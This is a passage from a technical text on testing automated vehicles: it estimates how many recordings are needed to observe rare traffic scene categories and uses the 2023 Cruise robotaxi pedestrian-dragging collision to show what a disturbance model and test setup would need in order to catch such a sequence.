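For a new category that occurs once in 1,000 scenes, the 9,841 scenes are more than enough when the traffic is sorted into 64 categories, but less than a third of what is needed when the same traffic is sorted into 128. The number needed probably jumps because the finer sorting produced some categories with only one scene. A category that appears once in 9,841 scenes takes about 29,500 recordings to reappear with 95% confidence.

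Even the larger numbers are optimistic, because the calculation adds only one unknown category. If 100 categories were missing, each with a share of 1 in 1,000, the probability that 3,000 recordings would include all of them is only about 0.6%. The network also assigns every scene to the nearest existing category, so it could count a new kind of event under an old category. The team selected roughly equal numbers of scenes with no lane change, a change to the left and a change to the right, so the shares do not match those on a real motorway.

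The Good–Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next recording belongs to a new category, without requiring a guess about how common the missing category is. It divides the number of categories seen exactly once by the number of recordings. With 20 such categories in 10,000 recordings, the chance is about 0.2%. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous a new category would be.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

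A documented accident can be used to test whether a model of disturbances is complete. The collision between a Cruise robotaxi and a pedestrian in San Francisco is better documented than the more recent Austin school bus case. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) described the collision to the US road safety regulator, and Koopman assembled a timeline from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. In the Austin case, the official findings published in March 2026 were preliminary, and International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported in November that regulators were still examining whether Waymo's software fix had worked.

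| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian enters a crosswalk ahead of the robotaxi and a car in the next lane |
| −4.7 | She stops in the other car's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her without braking |
| −0.8 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 | The robotaxi stops, then starts to pull over almost immediately |
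| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

The robotaxi accelerated while a pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned component predicted that she would clear the lane in time. Braking as soon as she re-entered the lane would have avoided the impact. Afterwards, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over.

A disturbance model that included this sequence would need a pedestrian who stops halfway, a driver who fails to brake, and a struck person who lands in the next lane. A limit of one change per road user would still allow the first two. The third is easier to overlook because the model must let other road users collide with one another. Running the variants would take little computation. Nine choices for when the pedestrian stops (including never), two for the driver and ten landing positions give at most 180 sequences,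 and 17 one-second steps cover the whole event.

The simulated landing positions would have to vary enough to cover both accounts of the crash. According to Cruise's recall report, the pedestrian was thrown onto the ground in front of the robotaxi, whereas Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on its hood before it ran over her. The simulator would also have to represent a person under the car and the sensors' blind spots near the bumper.

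Even a campaign with all these disturbances could have missed the dragging. If the tester ends each run at the first violation, this run stops at the impact, before the car pulls over. If the tester discards runs in which another driver makes a collision unavoidable, this run might end 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi touches the pedestrian. To find the dragging, the tester needs a separate requirement, such as "after an impact, the car stays still until a person has checked the scene", and a simulation that continues beyond the impact.

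Neither of the recording-based catalogues described above could have contained the sequence, because Roßberg and colleagues' categories describe three seconds of motorway traffic and Glasmacher and colleagues' points describe pairs of speeds. The investigation reports exclude safety engineering from their scope, so they do not establish whether Cruise's own tests included anything similar. Koopman quotes staff who called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", which suggests the staff had not planned for it.

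After the accident, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo's cars drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months to mid-March 2026. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet driving that distance would have had roughly one to ten such collisions.
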